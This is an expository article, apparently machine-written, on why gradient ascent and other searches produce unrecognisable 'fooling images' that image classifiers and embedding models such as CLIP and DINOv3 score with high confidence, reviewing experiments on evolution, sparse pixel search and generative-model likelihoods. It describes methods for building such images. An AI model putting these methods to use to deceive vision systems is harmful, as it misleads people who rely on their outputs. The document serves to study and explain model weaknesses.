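# Why gradient ascent on pixels gives unrecognisable pictures of what an image classifier detects

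## How gradient ascent is used to picture what a network detects

Activation maximisation is a method for finding out what an image-recognising neural network has learned to detect. A researcher picks one part of the network, such as its output for "bell pepper", and searches for the picture that makes this part respond most strongly. The usual search method is gradient ascent. A computer starts from random noise, works out how the response would change if each pixel got slightly brighter or darker, changes every pixel a little in the direction that raises the response, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times.

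When gradient ascent adjusts pixels to raise a network's "bell pepper" score, with no other constraint, it produces something closer to coloured static than to a bell pepper, yet the network classifies it as a bell pepper. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) show this example in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, using a standard classifier called CaffeNet. It is harder than it seems to tell whether the search or the network is responsible.

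### Images, layers and scores

A computer stores a colour photograph as a list of numbers. A common input size for classifiers is 224 by 224 pixels, and each pixel has three values, for red, green and blue, so the list has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 entries. The list can be treated as a point in a space with 150,528 dimensions. Every possible picture of that size, whether a photograph or random static, is a point in this space, and changing a picture slightly moves its point a short distance.

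A convolutional classifier turns this list into scores in stages called layers. The first layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them and adds up the products, so the result is large where the image resembles the filter. One filter's results at all positions form a channel. The network then applies a simple non-linear function to the channels, often one that sets negative numbers to zero, and the next layer applies its own filters to the output. Early filters tend to respond to edges, later ones to textures and parts of objects. A "unit" is whichever part of the network a researcher chooses to visualise, which can be a single neuron (one filter at one position), a whole channel, or the output for a class.

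The last layer gives one number per class. These numbers are the logits, raw scores that can take any value, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

where $s_c$ is the logit of class $c$. Suppose a toy classifier has three classes and gives a picture the logits 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for car. The exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 1, which add up to 63. The network's confidence, meaning the softmax probability it gives to a class, is then 86.7% for cat, 11.7% for dog and 1.6% for car. Now alter the picture so that the logits become 3, −2 and −4. The score for cat has gone down, yet the confidence in cat has risen to 99.2%, because the other two scores fell further. High confidence can therefore come from a lot of evidence for one class or from very little evidence for the rest.

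### One run from noise

Write $a(x)$ for the response of the chosen unit to an image $x$. Activation maximisation looks for

$$x^* = \arg\max_x a(x)$$

and gradient ascent approaches it by repeating the update

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta \, \frac{\partial a}{\partial x}$$

The gradient $\partial a/\partial x$ is a list of 150,528 numbers, one for each pixel value, and each gives the rate at which the response changes as that value changes. The step size $\eta$ sets how much the picture changes at each step. The network's weights stay fixed throughout. Training uses nearly the same method to adjust the weights instead of the image, reducing the classifier's errors on a fixed set of photographs.

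We can check the method in the first layer, where the right answer is known. A first-layer unit computes a weighted sum, $a(x) = w \cdot x$, so its gradient is $w$ at every image. Each step adds a little more of $w$ to the picture, and the filter gradually emerges from the noise. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) named the method activation maximisation in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, and pointed out that the best input for such a unit is proportional to its filter. But doubling the picture's contrast doubles the response, so there is no maximum without some limit. Erhan and colleagues therefore rescaled the image after every step to the average magnitude of the training examples.

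Deeper units have no such simple answer, so the run has to be followed step by step. For the bell pepper output, the computer fills the image with random pixel values and passes it through the network, which gives some unremarkable logit. It then works backwards through the layers to get the gradient (this is back-propagation, which is also used in training) and takes a step. A small step raises the logit by about $\eta$ times the squared length of the gradient. If the step is too large, the gradient no longer applies at the new picture and the logit may even drop, so researchers pick $\eta$ by trial and error. The run ends when the logit passes a chosen threshold or stops rising by much, or after a fixed number of steps.

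Early on, the picture still looks like the noise it started from, though the logit is already climbing. Later it fills with harsh colours and high-frequency patterns, in which the values swing sharply from one pixel to the next. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, report that carefully tuning the step size does not remove these patterns. They also report that a long enough run tends to bring out some of what the unit detects, but that noise still dominates the image.

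The method described so far is naive gradient ascent, which works on raw pixels with no further guidance. Most published pictures come from a modified version, usually one with a regulariser, which is a penalty or random transformation that discourages unnatural images. A regulariser is one way to build in an image prior, which is any assumption about what images look like, whether someone wrote it by hand or a model learned it from photographs.

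### Logit or probability

For a class output, the search can maximise either the logit or the probability. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the logit because, as the cat example illustrates, a search can raise the probability by lowering the other classes' logits. They also tried maximising the probability and got less visually prominent results.

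The choice seems right in practice, but the explanation is not settled. The gradient of the softmax probability is

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x} = p_c \left( \frac{\partial s_c}{\partial x} - \sum_k p_k \frac{\partial s_k}{\partial x} \right)$$

and the factor $p_c$ in front matters a great deal at the start. A classifier with 1,000 classes that spread its confidence evenly over a noise image would give each class a probability of 0.001, which shrinks the gradient a thousandfold. Perhaps, then, the probability is just a hard thing to climb. Nguyen and colleagues lean this way and recommend the logarithm of the probability, whose gradient lacks that factor. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert raised the same possibility, but an equivalent trick gave them no clear improvement over the raw probabilities.

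Maximising a logit also has a drawback, because the objective doesn't favour features that distinguish the class from similar ones. An image that maximises the logit for "hartebeest" is likely to raise the logit for "impala" as well, since the two antelopes look alike.

### Why researchers do not just look through photographs

An easier way to find images that a unit responds to is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and keep the nine that produce the strongest responses. These are recognisable because they are photographs. A researcher can also inspect the photographs that produce moderate responses, which a search for the maximum never shows.

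A photograph that makes a unit respond shows the cause of the response along with whatever usually accompanies it. If a unit responds to a bird on a branch, it may be detecting the bird or the branch. More photographs of birds on branches will not settle which, and the collection may have none that shows one without the other. Synthesis avoids this problem because the computer changes pixels only to increase the unit's response. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) notes, in discussing units that detect curves, that everything in the resulting image is there because it made the unit fire more.

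Nguyen and colleagues synthesised images to make a captioning network output "A bird is sitting on a branch", using a separate image-generating network to keep the pictures realistic. The resulting images showed trees and branches but no birds. When they then erased the bird from a photograph, the network still captioned it as having one. Looking through correctly captioned photographs of birds would probably never have exposed this error.

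That is a good argument for synthesis, but it doesn't guarantee a useful picture. The static that the network classifies as a bell pepper also contains a great deal that the search added because it raised the response. It meets the causal standard, but the researcher can't learn from it what the network detects. For the picture to be useful, a person must be able to interpret it, and what it shows must also activate the unit in real photographs.

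Two experiments suggest that people learn little or nothing more from synthetic pictures than from photographs. For *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues recruited 323 participants online and showed most of them nine reference images for a unit. The participants then saw two copies of a photograph, each with a square patch covering a different spot, and had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. Guessing would give 50%. People with synthetic references got 68% right, people with photographs or other alternatives 66 to 67%, and people with no references 60%. In an earlier experiment by the same group, *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), participants had the simpler task of choosing which of two images activated a unit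 strongly. They got 92% right with photographs as references and 82% with synthetic pictures. The synthetic pictures in both experiments were regularised, so naive ones would presumably do worse.

Zimmermann and colleagues also doubt, more basically, that knowing where a function peaks helps much in understanding how it behaves elsewhere. Synthesis is still useful in a way that photographs are not, as the missing bird shows. It works best as a source of hypotheses to check against real images.

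### From digits to ImageNet

The idea comes from neuroscience. In the 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed pictures to a cat while recording from single cells in its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for a bar of light at a particular angle. An artificial network allows a much more direct version of the experiment, because its gradient gives the direction to change the picture to make a unit respond more strongly.

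Erhan and colleagues tried this in 2009 on small networks that had learned from unlabelled images, either handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels or patches of natural scenes of 12 × 12. They hoped that the input a unit responds to most would give a good first idea of what the unit does, and the method worked better than they had expected. Units in the third layer produced shapes resembling digits, or corners. They ran each search from nine random starting images, and most runs arrived at roughly the same pattern. This surprised them, because a unit's response is not guaranteed to have a single peak. With patches of 20 × 20 pixels, the runs no longer agreed. Erhan and colleagues suspected that larger images were too complex, but thought convolutional networks would probably still yield good pictures, even with large inputs.

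A 20 × 20 grey patch has 400 numbers, while a 224 × 224 colour image has about 150,000. In 2013, Simonyan and colleagues applied the method at this larger scale, using a convolutional network trained on ImageNet's 1.2 million labelled photographs to recognise 1,000 classes. Each class output has a name, so anyone can check whether the picture matches it. They started from a zero image, which for their network meant the average training photograph, and added a penalty on large pixel values. Viewers can make out the classes in the resulting pictures, which often show several aspects of the object in one frame.

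"Deep Inside Convolutional Networks" describes generating an image that is "representative of the class in terms of the ConvNet class scoring model". This combines two aims, representing the class and scoring highly, but an image can get the highest possible score from the network without representing the class at all.

Researchers still use gradient ascent and still have to deal with noisy pictures. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, apply it to three convolutional networks and to a vision transformer, a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of patches. They report that searching over raw pixels often gives noisy images, so they search over the image's frequencies instead. *SALVE* (2025) visualises features that a second network has extracted from a classifier's activity. It starts from random noise and uses penalties and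 random transformations to keep the pictures smooth. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026), which visualises features inside image generators, treats the drift towards high-frequency noise as well known.

### Existence and selection

Researchers often compare these pictures to adversarial examples. An adversarial example is a photograph that someone has changed slightly so that a network misclassifies it, although people see no relevant change. For example, the network might label a changed photograph of a school bus "ostrich". Naive gradient ascent starts from noise instead of a photograph, so it begins far from the natural-image distribution, the probability distribution that real photographs, including the training images, are assumed to come from.

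The claim that the network gives high scores to images people cannot recognise (existence) is separate from the claim that the search returns those images when recognisable ones would also score highly (selection). Concluding from the static that the network has learned nothing like a bell pepper confuses the two.

One high-scoring image of static, however it was found, is enough to prove that such images exist. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) produced many, with and without gradients, in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*. To show that the search favours static over recognisable pictures, someone has to produce a recognisable picture that scores comparably well and explain why the search missed it. If no such picture exists, the search is working properly and static is a fair answer to the researcher's question. If such pictures do exist, a different search might find them with the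 same weights and objective.

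## Fooling images: high confidence in unrecognisable pictures

A fooling image is a picture that people cannot recognise but that a network assigns to a class with high confidence, such as the static that CaffeNet classifies as a bell pepper. Nguyen and colleagues introduced the term in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, and researchers still repeat their experiments on newer networks.

A fooling image is one that the classifier labels with high confidence but people cannot recognise. A computer can check the confidence in a fraction of a second, but checking recognisability requires an experiment with people, and the result depends a good deal on what the experimenter asks them.

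### How a fooling image differs from an adversarial example

An adversarial example, such as the school bus that a network labels "ostrich", begins with a photograph $x$ whose correct class is $y$. The attacker looks for a second image $x'$ such that

$$D(x, x') \le \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad f(x') \neq y$$

where $f$ gives the class that the network ranks first, $D$ measures how far apart two images are, and $\varepsilon$ is a bound small enough that a person still sees a school bus.

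A fooling image needs no original photograph. The condition is

$$p_c(x) \ge \tau$$

for some class $c$ that people do not see in $x$, where $p_c$ is the network's confidence and $\tau$ is a high threshold, often 99%. The search usually starts from noise or a blank canvas, with no limit on how far the image may move from there. A person who looks at the result sees static, stripes or a few dots.

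Unlike the school bus, which the network mislabels, static has no correct label among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. A classifier without a "none of these" option still has to rank one of them first. It could do so harmlessly by spreading its confidence almost evenly over the classes, so its high confidence needs another explanation.

### Breeding pictures for a classifier

Nguyen and colleagues tested two convolutional networks. AlexNet classifies ImageNet photographs, and the top prediction of the version they used is wrong for 42.6% of images. LeNet is a much smaller network that classifies the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset, with an error rate of 0.94%.

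Most of their images came from an evolutionary algorithm, which improves pictures by random change and selection, without computing a gradient. For each class, the algorithm keeps the picture that has scored highest so far. It repeatedly picks one of these pictures, alters a copy at random and runs the copy through the network. If the copy scores higher for any class than the picture kept for that class, it replaces that picture.

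Nguyen and colleagues stored the pictures in two ways. In the direct encoding, every pixel value is a separate number that starts at random and mutates independently. In the pattern encoding, a small network takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour. This network is built from functions such as sines and bell curves, so its pictures tend to have symmetry and repetition. Visitors to the website PicBreeder had used the same encoding to breed pictures by picking the ones they liked. Some of these pictures came to look like familiar objects, and AlexNet often gave them much the same labels as the visitors did, so the researchers hoped the encoding would also produce recognisable pictures when a classifier made the selection.

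With both the direct encoding and the pattern encoding, LeNet's median confidence reached 99.99% within 200 generations, though the pictures looked nothing like handwritten digits. LeNet may have learned too little from MNIST, which has only 60,000 training images. AlexNet, trained on 1.3 million images, resisted the direct encoding better. After 20,000 generations its median confidence over all classes was only 21.59%, although 45 classes had an image of static at 99% or more. But the pattern encoding reached a median of 88.11% on AlexNet in just 5,000 generations.

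The evolved patterns' median confidence of 88.11% is about the same as the median for photographs that AlexNet classifies correctly. Nguyen and colleagues ran ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs through the network and found a median confidence of 60.3% overall and 86.7% for the correctly classified ones. This comparison favours the patterns, because only the patterns were selected for their confidence scores. Even so, a user who saw only the confidence could not tell a typical pattern from a typical correctly classified photograph.

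Fooling images were hardest to produce for the dog and cat classes. ImageNet has many dog and cat breeds, so the network saw more pictures of these animals in training, which may have made it harder to fool. Or the softmax may be responsible, because a picture can't get high confidence as a Japanese spaniel unless it scores low as a Blenheim spaniel.

The third method in "Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled" was gradient ascent. It started from the average of the ImageNet images plus a little noise and followed the gradient of the softmax probability until that probability passed 99.99%. Most of the pictures were unrecognisable, though adding a regulariser made them clearer at slightly lower confidence. Confidence rose quickly, so the softmax probability isn't always as hard to maximise as its tiny initial gradient suggests.

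Many of the evolved patterns repeat one element, and when Nguyen and colleagues erased some of the copies, the network's confidence often dropped slightly. Apparently each extra copy adds evidence for the class, even when no real object would have so many. The researchers took this as a sign that the network learns parts and textures more than the overall structure of objects.

### Other networks and retraining

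A fooling image might exploit an accident of one network's training. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues trained a second copy of each network from a different random start, then tested each copy on the patterns they had evolved for the other. On ImageNet, the two copies gave the same top label for 64.4% of the images, but both gave 99% confidence or more for only 6.1%. For MNIST, the figures were 46.0% and 27.3%. Between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which has a different design, agreement fell to about one image in five. A fooling image therefore contains something that several networks respond to, but it is also heavily fine-tuned to one of them.

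Requiring several networks to agree helps less than one would expect from these numbers, because the search can target all of them at once. When images were scored by the average confidence of three differently built networks, evolution still found images that scored at least 90% for 231 of the 1,000 classes.

Adding fooling images to the training set under their own label did not stop new ones from fooling the network in MNIST experiments by Nguyen and colleagues. They retrained the network, evolved new images against it, added those to the training set, and repeated this until they had 15 networks. By then about a quarter of the training images were fooling images, but new ones still reached a median confidence of 99.15%.

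On ImageNet, one round of the same remedy with 9,000 fooling images cut the median confidence that newly evolved images reached from 88.1% to 11.7%, without making the network worse at classifying photographs. But when shown 70 recognisable PicBreeder pictures, the retrained network put 45 of them in the fooling class. It had learned to detect the style of the pattern encoding, whether or not a picture showed anything recognisable. The retraining therefore makes this generator less useful to an attacker, but whether it would work against another remains open.

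### Newer networks and emptier pictures

AlexNet dates from 2012, and later classifiers make far fewer errors. In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) repeated both evolutionary searches on AlexNet and then ran them on ResNet-50, a deeper convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. They also wrote a simpler search, which starts from a black image and tries 50,000 changes, one at a time. Each change gives a random value to one of the three colours of a randomly chosen pixel, also picked at random. The search keeps the change only if it raises the network's confidence in the target class.

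The table gives the median confidence across ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Where there are two figures, the first comes from roughly the original number of tries per class and the second from 50,000 tries per class.

| Network | Pattern encoding | Direct encoding | Sparse search | Pixels changed in sparse search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 90.8%, then 99.2% | 25.9%, then 99.9% | 96.9% | 2.35% |
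| ResNet-50 | 51.6%, then 81.8% | 28.7%, then 79.5% | 98.0% | 1.25% |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.5%, then 92.4% | 95.1%, then 99.5% | 99.6% | 3.62% |

The first AlexNet figures are close to the original 88.11% and 21.59%, but with about six times as many tries, the direct encoding rises from 25.9% to 99.9%. AlexNet seemed to resist static mostly because the search stopped early.

The sparse search leaves at least 96% of the image black. It succeeded for 89% of classes on AlexNet, 96% on ResNet-50 and all of them on ViT-B/16. Success cannot require high confidence, since the short direct run on AlexNet had a success rate of 65% with a median confidence of only 26%. The medians also hide a minority of classes for which high confidence was hard to reach. The mean confidence in the sparse search is 75% for AlexNet and 80% for ResNet-50, but 99% for ViT-B/16.

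The transformer was surprisingly easy to fool. Its median confidence reached 95% after 13,700 tries per class. However, the comparison covers one transformer and two convolutional networks, which is too few to say that transformers in general are easier to fool.

Gupta and colleagues also retrained all three networks with an extra fooling class, and concluded that retraining offers no meaningful resilience. On AlexNet, images from the pattern encoding still reached 84% confidence, compared with 11.7% in the original experiment. The sparse search reached at least 97% on every network, though with three times as many tries. Retraining clearly worked only for ResNet-50 against the direct encoding, where median confidence dropped from 79.5% to 2.6%.

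Their conclusion seems too strong, because the newer experiment shows only that retraining the final layer fails. With the other layers fixed, the networks could reweight the features they already had but could not learn new ones. Nguyen and colleagues retrained the whole network, which may well be why they got a much better result on AlexNet.

### What searches without gradients settle

The sparse search and both evolutionary searches use only the network's output. All three find fooling images, so the use of gradients can't explain why such images exist. A search that keeps every improvement is arguably a crude form of gradient ascent, but the sparse search makes large random changes to pixel values instead of small steps along a slope, and its final images still score highly.

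The pattern encoding is more suggestive for the claim about selection. It produced recognisable pictures when people selected the images, but mostly unrecognisable ones when a network selected them, again without any gradient. A preference for unrecognisable images may therefore not be limited to gradient ascent either. Proving this would require recognisable patterns that score as highly as the evolved ones.

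### Networks that compare images instead of classifying them

Many current vision systems have no fixed list of classes. They turn an image into an embedding, a list of numbers, and compare it with other embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and around 0 when they are unrelated. CLIP was trained on images with captions and puts both in one space, while DINOv3 was trained on images alone. Neither outputs a confidence, so an unrecognisable image can be a fooling image for them only in an extended sense, when its embedding is more similar to a target embedding than those of competing images are.

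In *SPOOK*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) applied the sparse search to OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, and to DINOv3. They started from a white canvas and kept each random edit that raised the image's similarity to a chosen target, such as the caption "a photo of a Irish water spaniel". An image counted as a success if its target then ranked first among 1,000.

On OpenCLIP, this worked for 94.1% of ImageNet class captions and 87.6% of captions from Flickr30k, a collection of captioned photographs. On DINOv3, where each target was the average embedding of a class's photographs, it worked for 85.8%. The search changed an average of between 0.28% and 0.61% of the image's 150,528 values (about 400 to 900), and the results look like white paper with a few coloured dots. For ImageNet captions on OpenCLIP, these images had an average similarity to the target of 0.33, compared with 0.27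 for real photographs of the class. Images with the same number of randomly chosen dots did no better than chance.

Gupta and colleagues tested whether the dots are a faint sketch of the object, too sparse for people to make out. They blended each dotted canvas gradually into a photograph of its target, pixel by pixel, and measured the similarity score along the way. If the dots were a weak version of the photograph, the score should stay high. Often it fell sharply in the middle and recovered only near the photograph. They conclude that the dots and the photograph get high scores in different ways. That is plausible, but they only tested blends between a blank canvas, a dotted canvas and a photograph. A blend of two photographs of different spaniels might also score poorly halfway, and without that comparison it is hard to say how strongly the dip supports their conclusion.

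These images are also fragile. On OpenCLIP, JPEG compression cut the success rate from 94% to 14% in a small test. Images made for one version of OpenCLIP worked only about 1% of the time on another version that cuts the picture into larger patches. The search almost always failed when it started from random noise instead of a white canvas. That test used one simple search with a limited number of tries, so it doesn't show that noise-like images cannot match a target.

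A single image can even match many targets at once. In *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023) searched for an image whose lowest similarity to any caption in a set was as high as possible. When the captions were the titles of ten famous paintings, one unrecognisable image made by gradient steps from noise had a similarity of at least 0.54 to all ten titles. Each real painting had a similarity of about 0.3 to its own title.

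They then targeted 25 ImageNet classes with a single image and counted how many validation photographs of those classes it outscored. The image found by gradient search from noise outscored 99.92% of them. An image found without gradients, by evolving the input to an image decoder, outscored 97.92%. One image cannot depict 25 different things better than nearly all the photographs of them, so a high similarity score here cannot mean that the image shows the target.

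A third version started from an ordinary photograph, changed each pixel value by at most 15 of 256 levels, and beat 99.76%. Freiberger and colleagues count it as the same kind of image because what it shows has nothing to do with the captions. It is closer to an adversarial example by the definitions above, since people can still see what is in the photograph.

Their explanation is specific to models like CLIP. Embeddings of captions and of photographs lie in separate regions, so even a photograph that fits its caption perfectly scores only about 0.3, which leaves plenty of room for images unlike any photograph to score higher. When they moved the two regions closer together, the image that had beaten 99.92% of photographs beat only 3.2%. A new search against the altered model still found one that beat 63.2%. The gap between the regions therefore matters a great deal, but it can't be the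 whole explanation, because the sparse search also works on DINOv3, which doesn't use captions.

### When people know the label

Nguyen and colleagues did not test whether people could recognise their images, and they noticed that some make sense once you know the label. The "baseball" has red stitching on white, and the "starfish" has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water. A few, such as the chain-link fence, clearly look like their class.

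Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed 48 of the evolved patterns to about 200 people online and asked them to guess the network's label. When people chose between the network's label and a random one from the set, they picked the network's label 74% of the time, against 50% for guessing. When they chose from all 48 labels, 88% of participants did better than chance. People also did better than chance on eight images of static from the direct encoding. Zhou and Firestone concluded that people can intuitively predict a network's answers fairly reliably.

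Scoring "better than chance" can take very few right answers, however. With 48 labels and 48 images, a participant who guesses gets one right on average, so two right answers were enough to count. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, calculated that 45% of blindfolded people would have passed. In their reanalysis of the data, people picked the network's label for about 10% of the images, compared with 2% for guessing. A small number of images, such as the fence, accounted for much of this agreement.

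They also varied the wrong answers people could choose from. AlexNet classifies one pattern, a fluorescent orange curve, as a volcano. People pick "volcano" fairly easily when the other options are random, but here the others were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which the curve could also resemble. Across ten such images, people agreed with the network 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. AlexNet had more than 99% confidence in its answer with all 1,000 classes to choose from.

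In the experiment closest to naive gradient ascent, Dujmović and colleagues started from random pixels and followed the gradient until AlexNet or ResNet-18 had more than 99% confidence in a class. Participants saw five real photographs of the class and had to pick which of three generated images matched it. They did no better than chance, either overall or on any single image. However, each run stopped as soon as it passed the confidence threshold. Olah and colleagues reported that much longer runs tend to bring out more of what a unit detects, so people might do better with images from those.

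"People cannot recognise" therefore needs to mean that someone who hasn't been told the label would not name the class. Zhou and Firestone doubt that their participants could have named the objects without seeing the options. They compare the images to a cloud that looks like a dog but doesn't appear to be a real one. By this definition, the orange curve is a fooling image but the chain-link fence isn't. The stricter test matters for activation maximisation because a researcher who generates an image of a bell pepper already knows the label, and so may see more in the picture than is there.

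### Photographs degraded beyond recognition

The other hard case starts from a photograph, like an adversarial example, and ends with an image that people can't recognise. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, reverses both of the usual conditions:

$$D(x, x') > \varepsilon_l \quad \text{and} \quad f(x') = y$$

The change must be larger than a bound $\varepsilon_l$, and the network must still classify the image correctly. The method takes gradient steps that favour the correct class, and whenever the image comes too close to the original photograph, it moves the image back out to the required distance.

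On CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs in ten classes, a ResNet-18 gave the correct label with a confidence of about 1.0 at every size of change. In a small pilot, five people correctly named 85% of the original photographs, 63% after a moderate change, 37% after a larger one and 8% after the largest, where they mostly answered that they couldn't tell. The 8% comes from 12 judgements, so it is a rough estimate, but the overall fall is too steep to be due to chance.

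These degraded photographs count as fooling images once the change is large enough, because the definition depends only on what people see and how confident the network is, not on the starting image or whether the label was once correct. In Borji's series, the network's confidence stays flat while human recognition fades, so there is no sharp boundary between a degraded photograph and a fooling image. Where one draws it depends on how many recognition failures one requires.

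The network's confidence is less clearly unfounded for the degraded CIFAR-10 images. A second network that had no part in making them classified 48.5% of the most degraded ones correctly, compared with 10% expected by chance and 14.5% when the same amount of random noise was used instead. The images therefore retain some information about the object that another network can use but people apparently can't. Little of this shared information remains in larger ImageNet photographs. A second network kept the label for 10% of those images at one level of change and for none at a higher level, while the network that guided the search still classified them with certainty.

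Borji also tested a network trained on photographs with worst-case small changes, a method called adversarial training. This network withstood 45% of ordinary adversarial attacks, while the undefended network withstood none. It did no better against the large changes, keeping the original label every time.

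## Why a classifier can be confident about images unlike its training data

A classifier is ordinarily trained only on labelled photographs, so its confidence on static, or on a black canvas with a few coloured dots, doesn't affect its training error. High confidence on such images is therefore possible, but this alone doesn't make it likely. Some kinds of classifier are unsure about images unlike their training data, but convolutional networks are usually confident, because of the number of pixels, the softmax, and how their scores extrapolate beyond that data.

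### Labels without a model of images

A discriminative model learns $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of a label $y$ given an image $x$. A generative model learns how probable the images themselves are, $p(x)$, or the joint distribution $p(x, y)$. An ordinary classifier is discriminative, and training minimises its average loss over $N$ labelled photographs:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

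Static appears nowhere in this sum.

Nguyen and colleagues based their leading explanation of fooling images on this difference. A classifier divides the space of possible images into regions, one or more for each class, and a class's region may be far larger than the part its photographs occupy. The classifier can then be highly confident about an image deep inside the region, even if that image is far from any photograph. They suggested that a model of $p(x, y)$ would be harder to fool, because $p(x)$ would be low for a fooling image and a user could discount the label. They did not test this because generative models in 2014 could not handle images as large as ImageNet's.

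The remedy works only if someone actually looks at $p(x)$. A generative classifier gets its label probabilities from Bayes' rule,

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid y)\,p(y)}{\sum_k p(x \mid k)\,p(k)}$$

and here a low $p(x)$ cancels out. Suppose a model with two equally common classes gives some static a density of $10^{-900}$ as a cat and $10^{-903}$ as a dog. Both numbers are absurdly small, but the model's confidence in "cat" is 99.9%.

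A worse problem is that $p(x)$ may not be low for images unlike the training data. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a generative model called Glow on CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles, then measured the density it gave to other images in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher density. Unseen CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.46 bits, while photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset averaged 2.39. Each image has 3,072 values, so Glow gave a typical house number about $2^{3300}$ times the density it gave a typical unseen CIFAR-10 photograph. Two other types of generative model also gave the house numbers a higher density.

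In the same experiments, a plain grey image scored 0.59 bits, the highest density of all, and random noise scored 15.77 bits. A check on $p(x)$ would therefore reject noise easily. It might well accept the nearly empty images that also fool classifiers, though this is an extrapolation from the grey image.

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, say the problem is that image complexity influences these densities too much. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, argue instead that high density is the wrong thing to look for. A bell-shaped distribution in 3,072 dimensions has its highest density at the centre, but nearly all samples from it lie about 55 standard deviations away, since $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$.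 An image's density can therefore be too high for the image to be typical, as the grey one's presumably is, and a test for typicality caught several of the cases that density alone had missed. Part of the original hypothesis therefore still holds, because a generative model may contain the relevant information even when $p(x)$ alone is misleading.

The cause is still unsettled. Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, found that flow, autoregressive and diffusion models all assign higher density to simpler images. When they trained Glow on one cluttered image, it still ranked unseen photographs from simple to complex, in nearly the same order as the fully trained model. They also added faint noise to the SVHN house numbers, which raised the variance of the pixel values only from 0.05023 to 0.05027, and the density of the house numbers fell below that of CIFAR-10. This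 reversal is hard to reconcile with the 2018 experiments' suggestion that SVHN gets higher density because its variance is lower.

*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim, 2026) restores the expected order, in which familiar images get higher likelihoods than unfamiliar ones, by perturbing an image more strongly the less it resembles a stored set of familiar images. The correction works even when the model receives only noise in place of the image, so much of the effect must come from the comparison with stored images.

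Results are mixed on whether classifiers built from modern generators handle recognisable images of an unfamiliar kind better than discriminative classifiers do. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) reports that they do, though they still require an impractical amount of computation. In *CNS-Bench* (2025), however, a classifier based on a diffusion model lost 10.6 percentage points of accuracy when snow or a cartoon style was added to images, while two discriminative transformers lost 7 and 5. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025) found that a diffusion classifier did well on sketches but two other generative classifiers did not. That suggests the benefit comes from training to remove noise rather than from modelling $p(x)$.

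### Many tiny contributions

Large regions of image space with no training data explain why a classifier can make mistakes there, but not why its confidence should be high or why such small changes to an image can raise it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that networks behave too much like linear functions, and that when a linear function has very many inputs, small changes to each can add up to a large change in the output.

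Take a purely linear classifier, in which the logit of a class is $s = w \cdot x + b$. Move each of the $n$ inputs by a small amount $\varepsilon$, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative. Every input now contributes a small increase, and the total is

$$\Delta s = \varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i| = \varepsilon\, m\, n$$

where $m$ is the mean absolute weight. A 224 × 224 colour image has $n = 150{,}528$ inputs. Let $m$ be 0.01 and let each input move by 2/255, two steps on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels, which people would hardly notice. Then

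$$\Delta s = \frac{2}{255} \times 0.01 \times 150{,}528 \approx 11.8$$

If the classifier has 1,000 classes with equal logits, each class has a confidence of 0.1%. Raising one logit by 11.8 multiplies its exponential by about 134,000, which raises that class's confidence to 134,000 / (134,000 + 999), or about 99.3%.

Now move every input by the same 2/255 but choose the signs at random. Most contributions cancel, and the logit typically changes by

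$$\varepsilon\, m \sqrt{n} = \frac{2}{255} \times 0.01 \times 388 \approx 0.03$$

If all weights are the same size, the aligned change is 388 times as effective as the random one. The weight of 0.01 is only an illustration, and networks with more inputs tend to have smaller weights, but the ratio of $\sqrt{n}$ does not depend on the size of the weights. Random noise therefore hardly affects a linear classifier, while a gradient step of the same size can change its answer. Naive gradient ascent can also make changes much larger than 2/255, since it can move a pixel across the whole brightness range.

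A pattern that strongly changes a classifier's output need not look like anything recognisable. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it had an error rate of 1.6%. Changing every pixel by a quarter of the brightness range, up or down according to the sign of its weight, raised the error rate to 99%. This pattern of signs is the most damaging change of that size for that classifier, yet a person would not readily connect it with 3s and 7s.

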